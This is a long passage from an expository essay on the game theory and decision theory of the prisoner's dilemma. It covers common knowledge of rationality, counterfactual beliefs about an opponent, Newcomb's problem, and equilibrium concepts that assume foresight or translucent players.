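Neither common knowledge of rationality nor a common prior guarantees a Nash equilibrium in general. Aumann and Brandenburger give conditions that do for two players. A player's *conjecture* is the set of probabilities they assign to the other player's actions. If both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. If Row gives positive probability to an action by Column, that action must be a best reply to Column's conjecture, because Row knows that conjecture, Column's payoffs and that Column is rational. By the same reasoning, every action that Column thinks Row might choose is a best reply to Row's conjecture. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, so the two form a Nash equilibrium.

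Aumann and Brandenburger's result on Nash equilibrium needs only mutual knowledge when there are two players. With three or more, two players may disagree about what a third will do, so the result also requires a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples in which the result fails when one of these conditions is missing. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little.

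The proof implies that in the prisoner's dilemma, if Row knows Column's payoffs and knows that Column is rational in the standard sense, Row cannot think that Column might cooperate, because cooperating is never a best reply, whatever Column expects Row to do. So the answer to the first part of the question is yes. Common knowledge of the game and of rationality lets the players foresee that their choices will match, but at (D,D), where both defect.

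Dekel and Gul question Nash equilibrium as a general prediction. They think it is a strong assumption that players know each other's conjectures, and they urge caution about applications that rely on it. Their doubts don't strengthen the case for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection follows from dominance, which doesn't require players to know each other's conjectures.

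Brandl and Brandt showed in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (July 2026) that players reach equilibrium in certain two-player games even without mutual knowledge of rationality. They consider rules that pick out each player's "plausible" actions, both in the full game and in every smaller game made by removing actions. Such a rule must meet two conditions. *Rationality* requires all of a player's plausible actions to be best replies to the same belief about the opponent. *Inheritance* requires plausible actions to remain plausible when implausible ones are removed. If the full game and all the smaller games each have a unique Nash equilibrium, the only rule that meets both conditions is the one that picks the actions used in those equilibria.

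The variant with the payoff of 1.5 shows how inheritance can replace the assumption that Column knows Row is rational. Rationality makes D the only plausible action for Row but leaves Column's choice open. Once Row's implausible action, C, is removed, Row can only defect, so D is Column's only plausible action in the game that remains. By inheritance, anything plausible for Column in the full game must still be plausible in this smaller game, so C wasn't plausible for Column in the full game either. The players do need a shared understanding that judgments of plausibility survive the removal of implausible actions, so Brandl and Brandt have replaced one assumption about how the players understand each other with another.

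Brandl and Brandt name the prisoner's dilemma among the games their result covers. The result changes little there, because the rationality condition alone rules out C for both players. In a coordination game like Ann and Bob's, however, three different rules meet both conditions, and Brandl and Brandt give an example of a game with a unique equilibrium where no rule meets them. Their theorem, like Aumann and Brandenburger's for two players, doesn't extend to three or more players without further assumptions.

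### Why a match need not survive a deviation

Dekel and Gul use these ideas to explain what they think is wrong with the symmetry argument. They accept that rational players of the prisoner's dilemma will choose alike, but they think the argument wrongly assumes the players would still choose alike if one of them departed from rational play. Row and Column match because each does the rational thing. To test whether defecting is rational, Row has to compare it with cooperating, and so has to imagine departing from the choice predicted for a rational player. In that imagined case, the reason for expecting Column to match no longer holds.

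Dekel and Gul compare the symmetry argument with a one-person paradox from an earlier paper by Bonanno. A rational agent can choose $100 or $0, and so doesn't choose $0. In elementary logic, any statement "if P then Q" is true when P is false, so it is true that if the agent chooses $0, the agent gets at least $1,000. But $1,000 is more than $100, so a rational agent doesn't choose the $100 either, and no rational choice is left. The error is to keep assuming that the agent is rational while working out what would happen if the agent made the irrational choice. Dekel and Gul think the symmetry argument contains the same error, because it assumes that the players' choices will match even while Row considers switching.

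Their diagnosis works well against Hofstadter's version of the argument, in which the players match only because valid reasoning is the same for everyone. If Row makes a mistake, Column need not make it too, just as the schoolboy would still have written 39. The diagnosis works less well when the players match for some other reason. A replica that runs through the same process as Row will also reproduce Row's mistakes, so there is still reason to expect a match when Row does something irrational. Justifying defection against a replica therefore requires a further argument that Row should ignore this kind of match when deciding.

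Dekel and Gul discuss a puzzle of this kind from Piccione and Rubinstein. A forgetful driver passes two junctions that look the same, and at the second can't remember having passed the first. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver goes straight on with probability p at each junction, the expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Dekel and Gul hold that a driver who considers changing this plan at a junction should assume that the original plan still applies at the other one. Piccione and Rubinstein found this solution unconvincing because it treats one person as two. That objection hardly applies to two ordinary prisoners, who are different people, but it is harder to dismiss for a player and a replica. Dekel and Gul say that it is "not at all clear" whether finding a common cause of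 such paradoxes counts as resolving them.

The economist Ken Binmore replies more bluntly in *Why all the fuss?* (2015). When he behaved badly as a boy, his mother would ask what would happen if everybody behaved like that. He would silently answer that he wasn't everybody, and that if his behaviour didn't affect anyone else's, it didn't matter what would happen if it did. Binmore finds his mother's mistake in Spinoza, who argued that if reason recommended treachery to one man it would recommend it to all, and in Kant's rule that one should act only on maxims one could will to be universal laws. He regards the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma as trivial and thinks the interesting question is why so many scholars resist it. He suggests they do so because what everybody else is doing often is a good reason to do the same, as in a coordination game, where each player wants to match the other.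 It isn't a good reason in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant.

Binmore's reply is effective against anyone who argues from how good it would be if everyone cooperated. But the symmetry argument also makes a factual claim, that the other player *will* choose as Row does, and the boy who misbehaves has no reason to think this about other children. Pointing out that Row's choice doesn't affect Column's doesn't refute that claim. Answering it requires Dekel and Gul's further point about whether the two choices still match when Row deviates.

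### Beliefs that stay fixed

All these theorems assume that a player's beliefs about the other player stay the same while the player compares actions. Aumann states this assumption in a proof about correlated equilibrium, where he writes that if player 1 departs from a recommendation, "the payoffs change, but 1's information remains the same". The deletion of dominated strategies relies on the assumption too, because it compares two actions under one belief about the opponent. The best replies in Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem and the rationality condition in Brandl and Brandt's also rely on it.

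In the two-state example, both players cooperate at α, and Row fails the test of rationality because defecting would give 3. But Row doesn't get 3 in either state. Row defects only at β, where Column also defects and Row gets 1. Aumann and Brandenburger insist that players in such models are free to do something else, "but then the state is different". If Row takes this literally and compares α with β, cooperating is better, because it gives 2 instead of 1. The standard test doesn't allow this comparison, because it evaluates defection using the belief about Column that Row holds at α.

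The model doesn't specify which comparison to make because, as Bonanno points out, it contains what the players choose and believe, but not what they would believe if they chose differently. One can add a rule that specifies this. If the rule is that Row would still believe that Column cooperates if Row defected, then Row should defect, as the theorems imply. If the rule is that Row would then believe that Column defects, Row is right to cooperate at α. Bonanno finds no logical inconsistency in the second rule, though many theorists reject it because they think it gives Row's choice an influence over Column's that it can't have. The theorems therefore establish mutual defection for players who follow the first rule, and assume that rational players do.

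## If I chose differently, would you?

In all the theorems about common knowledge of rationality, Row's belief about Column stays fixed while Row compares actions. Row may cooperate if that belief instead depends on the action Row is considering. In Bonanno's example, Row believes that Column will cooperate if Row cooperates and defect if Row defects. Row then expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and so cooperates.

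The player who expects to be matched is rational by the minimal definition of rationality, which Bonanno uses. By the same definition, so were the people who gave up their jobs and sold their homes because Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, had predicted that God would take the chosen up to heaven on 21 May 2011. Their actions made sense given their beliefs, so anyone who calls them irrational is criticising those beliefs. Similarly, a critic of the player has to find something wrong with the expectation of being matched.

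Row's expectation that the other player would defect if Row did is at least consistent. In Bonanno's two-state model, both players cooperate at α and both defect at β. The expectation corresponds to a rule that takes Row from α to β when Row supposes defecting. This rule obeys the usual principles of coherent belief revision, such as that supposing something one already thought possible should only remove the possibilities that conflict with it.

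Consistency doesn't make the expectation correct. The model has no state in which Row defects and Column cooperates. If we add one, Row can follow a different rule, under which supposing that Row defects leads to that state, and Row then expects a payoff of 3 from defecting. Both rules are coherent, so logic gives no reason to prefer either.

### What to hold fixed

Stalnaker and Lewis developed the standard theory of sentences like "if I had defected, Column would have defected". On their theory, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds when, among the situations where P is true, Q is true in those most like the actual one. The theory leaves open which similarities matter most. Bonanno illustrates the problem with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because a fire on the bridge is more likely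 than all his level-headed friends going crazy at once. He gives more weight to his friends staying level-headed than to the bridge staying safe, and his father does the opposite.

Games raise the same problem. In Ann and Bob's coordination game, where each wants to match the other, Ann picks Low because she is certain that Bob will. To imagine her picking High, we must also change either her belief about Bob or her rationality. If she is still certain that he will pick Low, she is making a mistake, and if she is still rational, she must think that he might pick High.

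Whether a choice is rational depends on what the player believes would happen, not on what really would. Suppose Ann wants hot water and doesn't know that someone has swapped the labels on the taps. She isn't irrational for turning the tap marked "hot", even though the one marked "cold" would give her hot water. Now suppose Column is a computer that reads Row's move and copies it. Cooperating would get Row 2 and defecting only 1. But if Row doesn't know about the computer and is sure that Column will defect regardless, Row is rational to defect. The dispute is therefore about what Row may reasonably believe.

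### The independence condition

Game theorists usually rule out the expectation of a match, often without saying so, with a condition that Bonanno spells out. When Row supposes choosing differently, Row's beliefs about which actions Column might choose must stay the same, along with any probabilities Row gives them. Expecting a match violates this condition, because when Row supposes choosing D, Row stops believing that Column will cooperate and believes instead that Column will defect. A player who satisfies the condition will defect.

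The case for the condition starts from the fact that the players choose simultaneously. In a passage Bonanno quotes, Stalnaker says the players' choices in such a game are independent, so one player's choice can't influence what the others believe or do. The philosopher William Harper says that causal independence is "part of the idealization built into the normal form" (the payoff table). If they are right, Row can't consistently accept that this is the game and also think that switching to D would make Column switch.

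Defenders of the condition can agree that Row is certain the choices will match and still point out that (D,C) is causally possible, because nothing would stop Row from defecting while Column cooperates. A cook may be certain that she won't touch a hot pan, but she still has to consider what would happen if she did, because the burn is her reason for not touching it. In the same way, causal decision theorists hold that Row must consider what defecting would bring about, even if Row is certain that (D,C) won't happen. This is a better reply to the symmetry argument than insisting that the players might choose differently, because it rejects only the idea that Row is choosing between (C,C) and (D,D).

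However, someone can expect the players' choices to match without thinking that Row's defecting would *make* Column defect. They may believe only that Column will defect if Row does. The condition rules out both beliefs, but the argument from simultaneous choice counts only against the belief that Row's choice influences Column's.

### How Shin, Zambrano and Board state the assumption

Bonanno found only a few authors who had openly discussed this assumption for games of simultaneous choice. The economist Hyun Song Shin did so in 1992 by defining a distance between a player's possible states of mind. Suppose Row is certain of choosing C and assigns some probabilities to Column's actions. In Shin's framework, the nearest state in which Row chooses D has the same probabilities. Shin thus adopts the independence condition as an axiom. Unsurprisingly, the main result is that a choice is rational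 by Shin's standard exactly when it passes Aumann's test.

In 2004, Eduardo Zambrano proposed a different test, which compares Row's choice with an alternative using the beliefs Row would have if Row took the alternative. Bonanno illustrates this with a game in which each player can push ahead or yield. Both get 2 if both yield and 0 if both push. If only one pushes, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose both push, and Row knows that Column is pushing. Pushing fails Aumann's test, because Row would get 1 instead of 0 by yielding. But suppose that if Row yielded, Row would believe that Column was yielding too. Under that belief, pushing gives Row 4 and yielding gives 2, so pushing passes Zambrano's test. Zambrano's results imply that the two tests give the same result if Row's beliefs about Column would stay the same when Row chose differently.

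Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma never passes Zambrano's test. Row's belief can change under the test, but both actions are evaluated under the changed belief, and defecting is better under any single belief. To defend cooperation, one has to evaluate cooperating under one belief and defecting under another.

Oliver Board's 2006 definition of rationality allows Row's belief about what Column would do to vary with Row's own action. Row is *causally rational* if Row doesn't believe that some other action would yield a higher payoff. A player who believes the other would match their choice can therefore be causally rational in cooperating, even if that belief is false. In an example of Bonanno's, Row cooperates, believing that Column would defect if Row did. In fact, Column would have cooperated, and Row would have got 3 by defecting.

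Board proved that causal rationality coincides with Aumann's notion of rationality exactly when players believe that changing their own action would not change the others' actions. A theorist who accepts this independence assumption can therefore use Aumann's simpler models, which leave out what would have happened otherwise, without losing anything. Anyone who thinks self-interested players should cooperate has to reject the assumption.

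### Matching choices that don't affect each other

In a 1999 paper that Bonanno discusses, the philosophers Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green suggest that the players' choices could be certain to match, as a matter of natural law, even though neither choice affects the other. They compare this to a quantum phenomenon that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen described. Measurements on two widely separated particles can give perfectly correlated results, although nobody can use one particle to send a signal to the other. If two players were like such particles, Row could consistently believe both that the choices are causally independent and that Column will do whatever Row does.

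Bonanno acknowledges that this interpretation may be controversial. It answers the objection that anyone who expects the other prisoner's choice to match their own must believe that one choice influences the other. But it gives two ordinary prisoners no reason to expect their choices to match, since no known law of nature connects the choices of rational people.

A more familiar reason for independent choices to match is that they have a common cause. In an example from Aumann, one of three players knows that the other two went to business school, perhaps the same one, but doesn't know what the school teaches. This player can reasonably expect the other two to act alike, even though they act independently and the player can't guess what they will do. Game theorists widely accept such beliefs about other people. Bonanno argues that a player's belief that the opponent will match their choice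 might be far-fetched but isn't necessarily irrational, because it can rest on the same kind of common cause. Wolfgang Spohn has developed an equilibrium concept from this idea.

Aumann's third player, however, makes neither of the matching choices, and so could learn about one graduate's choice from the other's. Row is more like one of the graduates, whose own choice gives no further evidence about what the other will do.

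The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a similar idea into an argument that even evidential decision theory recommends defecting. *Impartiality and causal decision theory* applies the argument to a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose choices are highly correlated. A twin who is aware of their own deliberation and relevant beliefs and desires already has the evidence that these provide about the other twin, so their choice gives them no further evidence. The paper also points out that the argument depends on ignoring the possibility that a twin might fail to carry out their choice.

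Eells's argument is more convincing for twins with similar inclinations than for exact replicas. A twin can notice an inclination to cooperate before acting on it, and take it as evidence about the other twin. A replica may know all of its own beliefs and desires but not yet have worked out what to do, just as a schoolchild can know the rules of division without knowing what 507 divided by 13 is. Its counterpart will start from the same beliefs and desires and reach the same decision, so reaching a decision tells the replica something new about its counterpart.

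### Deliberating without predicting one's own choice

In the standard models, players are always certain of their own choices. Several philosophers and economists object that people can't know what they will choose while they are still deciding. Bonanno quotes the economist George Shackle, who wrote in 1958 that a person who could predict their own choice would have an "empty" decision problem. The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Spohn holds that a model of a decision should not assign probabilities to the agent's own actions. Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) derives such claims from a general principle against circularity in choice, analogous to the principles that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to deal with logical paradoxes.

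The restriction applies only to the choice a person is making now. The economist Itzhak Gilboa agrees that people can be quite sure they won't decide to jump out of a window tomorrow. He suggests treating tomorrow's decision as a different agent's. In a game with several moves, players can therefore predict their own later choices as they would anyone else's.

If Row can't predict the choice Row is now making, Row has no predicted choice to deviate from yet. The philosopher Keith DeRose argues that people deliberate using ordinary "if" sentences, such as "if I leave the office at four, I won't get stuck in traffic", which keep both options open. "If I had left at four, I wouldn't have got stuck" makes sense only later, and it implies that the speaker didn't leave at four.

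Bonanno's models follow this approach by specifying what players believe before they choose. Two states can then contain the same beliefs but different choices, one rational and the other not. We can judge these choices without considering what would have happened otherwise. Bonanno's *Rational play in games* applies the approach to games with several moves, including those with imperfect information.

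Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017) make a related complaint in *Mindreading and endogenous beliefs in games*. They say the usual models derive players' beliefs from the choices the players actually make, and so can't explain those choices. They propose a psychological account in which players form beliefs by simulating each other's reasoning.

Dropping self-prediction weakens one objection to the symmetry argument. Dekel and Gul object that Row imagines departing from the rational choice while still relying on rationality to make the two players' choices match. But if Row hasn't yet worked out which choice is rational, Row isn't imagining a departure from it.

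It also makes it easier to accept that the players' choices will match. If one copy of a newspaper has a misprint on the front page, the other copies do too. But if someone had altered one copy with a pen, the others would have stayed the same. Similarly, a player who is confident that the choices will match can accept that if Row defects, Column will too, without accepting that Column would have defected if Row had.

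Neither point establishes that Row should cooperate. If Row has yet to choose and thinks Column is equally likely to cooperate whatever Row does, Row still does better to defect. The ban on self-prediction also conflicts with the assumption that rationality is common knowledge, which implies that Row knows that Row is rational. If Row can work out that D is the only rational choice, Row can predict Row's own choice. So someone who defends cooperation by appealing to the ban has to limit what the players know or can work out while they are deciding.

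### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about which "if" should guide a choice mostly by discussing Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes gets the player $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. But players who take only the opaque box usually get $1,000,000, and those who take both usually get $1,000.

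Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that each player in a prisoner's dilemma faces this problem. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each player can take or decline $1,000, and gets $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* player declines. Taking the thousand is defecting. Row's payoffs are:

| | Column declines the thousand | Column takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| **Row declines** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
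| **Row takes it** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem the payoffs are the same, but the columns stand for what the predictor predicted.

Lewis gets from the predictor to the fellow prisoner by removing details that don't matter. The prediction can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction if the million depends on the outcome of some process from which one could predict the choice. The best such process is to put a replica of the player in the same situation and see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom copy, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus. With a million dollars at stake against a thousand, the puzzle arises even if the replica predicts the player's choice only slightly better than chance. The most readily available replica is another person in the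 same situation, such as the other prisoner.

Schmidt-Petri also argues that the prediction requires no supernatural powers. If both players want to maximise their payoffs, the symmetry of the prisoner's dilemma implies that they will behave alike, so it isn't surprising that someone can predict this.

Causal and evidential decision theory recommend different choices here because they use different probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, the evidential theory uses the probability that Column cooperates *given that* Row does. The causal theory instead uses something like the probability that Column *would* cooperate if Row did. When the choices are causally independent, this is just the probability that Column cooperates.

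Suppose Row thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Column will choose the same as Row, whichever choice Row makes. On the evidential calculation, declining is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Taking the thousand is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000, or $101,000, so Row should decline. For the causal calculation, let q be the probability that Column declines. Declining is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking the thousand is worth $1,000 more, so Row should take it whatever q is.

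Lewis would take the thousand no matter how alike the players are or how certain they are that they will choose alike. In his view, whether Row gets the million doesn't depend on what Row does, so taking the thousand always leaves Row better off. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis traces the disagreement to the two kinds of "if". People who take one box reason that if they take one box they will be millionaires, and if they take both they won't. Those who take both think they have no choice about whether the million is there.

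The title of Lewis's paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?", is the obvious taunt to defectors, since two cooperators get a million dollars each and two defectors get a thousand. A defender of defection can reply that this compares players who face different opponents. Whatever Column does, a player gets $1,000 more by defecting than by cooperating.

Some philosophers reject Lewis's account of what is up to the player. Leslie (1991) argues that one's choice can "quasi-cause" a double's matching choice without truly causing it. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue for taking one box by defending *backtracking* counterfactuals, which describe how the past would have been different if the player had chosen differently. They hold that some of these must be true for the story to be coherent. Price and Liu, in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, point out that causal decision theory also recommends taking one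 box if declining the thousand causes the predictor to have put the million there. They think this possibility is a problem for causal decision theorists.

These arguments are easier to apply to a predictor or a double than to two prisoners who know only that both are rational. Leslie imagines a player who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as possible, and has found that the predictor was right every time. This player has evidence that the prediction will match even a choice made on a whim. Two prisoners who expect to choose alike only because both are rational have no such evidence.

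### Certainty of a match and the four outcomes

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that a player who is certain the other will make the same choice is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023), Bermúdez argues that a prisoner's dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if the players are highly confident that they are similar enough to simulate each other. But players that confident can't take seriously the outcomes where only one of them cooperates, (C,D) and (D,C). Bermúdez holds that players in a prisoner's dilemma must take all four outcomes seriously, so he concludes that these players face a different problem.

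Badici rejects the first step, because Lewis's argument doesn't require much similarity. Even a poor replica provides some basis for a prediction, and each player already knows that the other is rational and faces the same choice. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) also sides with Lewis against Bermúdez. Badici's reply defends Lewis's comparison but doesn't help the symmetry argument, which requires the players to be confident of a match.

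Bermúdez's second step is therefore the more important one, and it excludes some cases that are still prisoner's dilemmas. If Row is certain that Column will defect, Row regards both outcomes in which Column cooperates as impossible, but Row is still in a prisoner's dilemma. With common knowledge of rationality in the standard sense, the players can rule out every outcome except (D,D), so by Bermúdez's standard they wouldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma either.

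Bermúdez could reply that players in the standard theory consider all four outcomes and then rule some out, while a player who expects a match excludes two from the start. But that is a criticism of how Row reasons and doesn't imply that Row is playing a different game. Bermúdez's conclusion is right for a game in which a machine forces Column to copy Row. Row is then choosing between payoffs of 2 and 1, and nobody disputes that Row should cooperate.

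Bermúdez later gave another reason to distinguish the two problems. A prisoner's dilemma is a *strategic* problem, in which at least two people choose, while Newcomb's problem is *parametric*, because only one person chooses and the environment fixes everything else. Bermúdez argues that the predictor isn't really a player, because it already knows what the chooser will do, doesn't strictly speaking choose and has no preferences about the outcome.

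Badici replies that a reliable predictor need not *know* the choice, could have predicted otherwise and presumably prefers to be right. But a predictor who only wants to be right would rather predict one-boxing if the player takes one box, so predicting two-boxing, unlike defecting for Column, isn't a dominant choice. *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (Sobel 1991) claims only that in some versions, but not all, the predictor and the chooser both prefer that the chooser takes one box and the predictor foresees it, although taking two and predicting two is an equilibrium.

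In an earlier paper that Badici discusses, Sobel distinguished being nearly certain that both players will choose alike from treating one's own choice as strong evidence of the other's. Suppose Row is 99 per cent sure of defecting and, on separate grounds, 99 per cent sure that Column will defect. Row is then about 98 per cent sure that they will choose alike. But if Row cooperates, Row should still be 99 per cent sure that Column will defect, because the grounds for expecting this have nothing to do with Row's own choice.

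Badici accepts that these cases exist but doesn't think they refute Lewis, because a good replica of Row must reason similarly, not just make a similar decision. Such cases are a more serious problem for the symmetry argument. Row might expect Column to defect simply because defecting is dominant for Column. Row can then be nearly certain of a match without having any reason to cooperate, even under evidential decision theory. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, Row expects 0.02 from cooperating and 1.02 from defecting.

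## Equilibrium concepts that assume foresight

Even if Row is sure that the choices will match, Row has no reason to cooperate unless Column's choice depends in some way on Row's. The independence condition in the standard theorems rules out any such dependence. Three formal theories replace that condition. They give different results for the prisoner's dilemma: one selects only mutual cooperation, one allows every outcome, and one allows (C,C), (D,D) and many mixtures.

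### Correct prediction in every possible world

In papers published in 1992 and 2000, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy described players who assume that the others will foresee their choices. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Fourny turned this idea into a solution for games in which players choose simultaneously, the *perfectly transparent equilibrium*. It rests on two assumptions about every *possible world*, meaning every way the game might have gone.

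*Necessary knowledge of strategies* means that in every possible world the players know what the outcome will be, so if Row had chosen differently, Column would have known it. *Necessary rationality* means that the players are rational in every possible world, so they would still have been rational if one of them had chosen differently. This is stronger than common knowledge of rationality, which concerns only how the players actually are.

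Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, explains how Dupuy's theory differs from standard theory with the example of a player, Mary, who picks S, as the other players expect. If she had picked T, the others would still have expected S in standard theory, but in Dupuy's theory they would have expected T.

To find the equilibrium, one deletes outcomes in rounds. Each round starts by finding the least that each action can pay a player, counting only the outcomes that remain. The highest of these minimums is the player's guaranteed payoff. One then deletes every outcome that gives some player less than that. In the game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the numbers are the same for both players:

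| Round | Least that C can pay | Least that D can pay | Guaranteed payoff | Outcomes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (C,D) and (D,C) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | (D,D) |

Only (C,C) remains. The first round's reasoning is fairly uncontroversial. Suppose the outcome were (C,D) and Row knew it. Row would get 0 but could have got at least 1 by defecting, whatever Column did, so cooperating would be irrational. The same argument applies to Column at (D,C).

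The second round relies on the new assumptions. Suppose the outcome were (D,D), which gives Row 1. If Row had cooperated, the outcome would have been (C,C) or (C,D). Row would still have been rational and would have known the outcome, which rules out (C,D), because a rational player doesn't knowingly end up with 0. Row would therefore have got 2 at (C,C), so it was irrational for Row to defect.

We still have to check that cooperating is rational at (C,C). If Row had defected, Column would have foreseen it and, being rational, would have defected too rather than get 0 at (D,C). Row would then have got 1 at (D,D) instead of 2. Cooperating is therefore rational for Row, and likewise for Column. The test for a Nash equilibrium would instead compare (C,C) with (D,C), where Row gets 3.

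Unlike Hofstadter's argument, which assumes that the players will choose alike, this one derives the match from the two assumptions. It can therefore also be used in games that aren't symmetric.

### Properties of the equilibrium

Fourny proves that a game has at most one perfectly transparent equilibrium if no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. As long as two or more outcomes remain, some player has at least two actions left, and the worst outcome of one action gives that player less than the other action guarantees. The next round of elimination deletes that outcome, so the process can stop only when one outcome or none remains.

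The other theorem is that the equilibrium is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. An outcome better for everyone would have passed every test that the equilibrium passed, so both would have survived, which the first theorem rules out.

Fourny gives an asymmetric game in which the equilibrium is better for both players than the Nash equilibrium:

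| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom strictly dominates Row's other two actions, and Column's best reply to it is Right. The only Nash equilibrium therefore gives Row 5 and Column 6. The perfectly transparent equilibrium is the outcome left after repeatedly eliminating those that give either player less than that player can guarantee. Row can guarantee 5 by playing Bottom, and Column can guarantee 3 by playing Right. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). With the others eliminated, Top guarantees Row 6 and Left guarantees Column 8, so only (6, 8) remains. Row plays a strictly dominated action in this equilibrium, and both players do better than at the Nash equilibrium.

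(C,C) is still the equilibrium under this method when Column's payoff for defecting alone is 9 instead of 3. The deletion procedure uses only the order of each player's payoffs, and raising 3 to 9 doesn't change that order. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning from a probable match can lead the players to choose differently.

Some games have no perfectly transparent equilibrium. One is a version of chicken in which both players get 2 if both yield and 0 if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. Yielding guarantees at least 1, so the first round deletes the outcome in which both push ahead. Pushing ahead then guarantees 3, because the other player can only be yielding. No outcome gives both players 3, so the second round deletes all the remaining outcomes.

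Superrational players would both yield in this game. Fourny's theory rules out that outcome because each player would rather push ahead, knowing that they can't both do so. When a symmetric game has a perfectly transparent equilibrium, that equilibrium is the superrational outcome. Fourny checked about 12 million games with three actions per player by computer, and about 9 million had such an equilibrium.

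### The contradiction that Dekel and Gul allege

Dekel and Gul object that the symmetry argument still assumes a player is rational while that player imagines making an irrational choice. Fourny's theory seems open to the same objection. To show that cooperating is rational at (C,C), Row compares it with (D,D). But the second round has already ruled out (D,D) for players who are rational in every possible world, so there is no possible world left in which Row defects. One could then "prove" anything about what Row would get by defecting, as in Bonanno's paradox of the agent who can choose $100 or $0.

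*Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (Fourny 2018) avoids this by limiting what the players can deduce. The model arranges possible worlds in levels. When a player imagines choosing differently, the imagined world is one level down, where everyone can deduce less. At the lowest level, the players treat every outcome as possible. The world in which Row defects can therefore be one where nobody has deduced that (D,D) is impossible. Defecting is rational for Row there because, as far as Row knows, cooperating might lead to (C,D) and a payoff of 0.

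With this change the theory is consistent, so Dekel and Gul's objection doesn't refute it. But in some possible worlds Fourny's players can't work out everything that follows from what they know, which the standard assumptions require. Fourny conjectures that no theory can combine full knowledge of the facts, full logical ability and rationality in every possible world. The claim that players are "rational in every possible world" is weaker than it seems, because Row defects in the imagined world for a reason that the actual Row knows is mistaken.

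Rationality and foresight can conflict even if the players only have to be right about what actually happens. Ismail (2022) proves in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games* that mutual knowledge of rationality is not always consistent with mutual knowledge that everyone's beliefs will turn out to be correct. The two are consistent in two-player zero-sum games. They are also consistent in the prisoner's dilemma under the standard test of rationality, because both players can defect and correctly expect each other to.

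A more serious problem for Fourny's theory is that it doesn't explain how Column's prediction could depend on what Row does. Fourny says that the players don't need telepathy, because the assumptions allow at most one outcome and logic is enough to find it. This explains how Column can know that Row will cooperate, but not why Column would have known if Row had defected. If Row defected by mistake, Column's reasoning would still lead to the conclusion that Row will cooperate.

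Dupuy answers that the theory doesn't have to be true of the players, as long as they believe it. Someone who thinks that others can tell what they will do does best to cooperate, even if others can't. Fourny suggests that honest people might hold this belief, and also young children who can't yet lie because they assume that everyone knows what they know. But knowing that the other prisoner is rational doesn't give a prisoner any reason to hold it.

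The assumption is more plausible in a thought experiment by the psychologist Richard Shiffrin, which Fourny describes. One person plays both roles in a game, choosing first for Row and then for Column, and in between takes a drug that erases the memory of the first choice. This player has some reason to think that if they had chosen differently as Row, they would also have chosen differently as Column. As with the replica, the two players share much more than rationality.

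### Translucent players

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) makes a weaker assumption. Its players are *translucent*, meaning a player may believe that if they switched actions, the other player would switch too. The theory doesn't require players to hold this belief or to predict correctly.

It replaces common knowledge of rationality with *common counterfactual belief of rationality*. Each player is rational and believes that the others would still be rational if she switched actions. Each player also believes, in the same counterfactual sense, that the others believe this, and so on without end. "Rational" here allows a player's expectation about the other to vary with the action she is considering.

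Halpern and Pass prove that the actions compatible with this assumption are those that survive the repeated deletion of *minimax dominated* actions. One action minimax dominates another if its worst possible payoff is higher than the other's best possible payoff. Minimax dominance is much harder to satisfy than strict dominance, which compares the two actions against the same choice by the other player.

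In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst payoff from D is 1 and the best payoff from C is 2, so D doesn't minimax dominate C. The worst payoff from C is 0 and the best from D is 3, so C doesn't minimax dominate D either. Both actions survive, so all four outcomes remain possible. The same holds in every prisoner's dilemma, because C is deleted only if the punishment for mutual defection is higher than the reward for mutual cooperation.

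Both actions survive because different beliefs can justify each. A player who expects the other to match their choice cooperates, and one who thinks the other's choice is fixed defects. Even (C,D) can occur if Row wrongly expects Column to match and Column thinks Row's choice is fixed.

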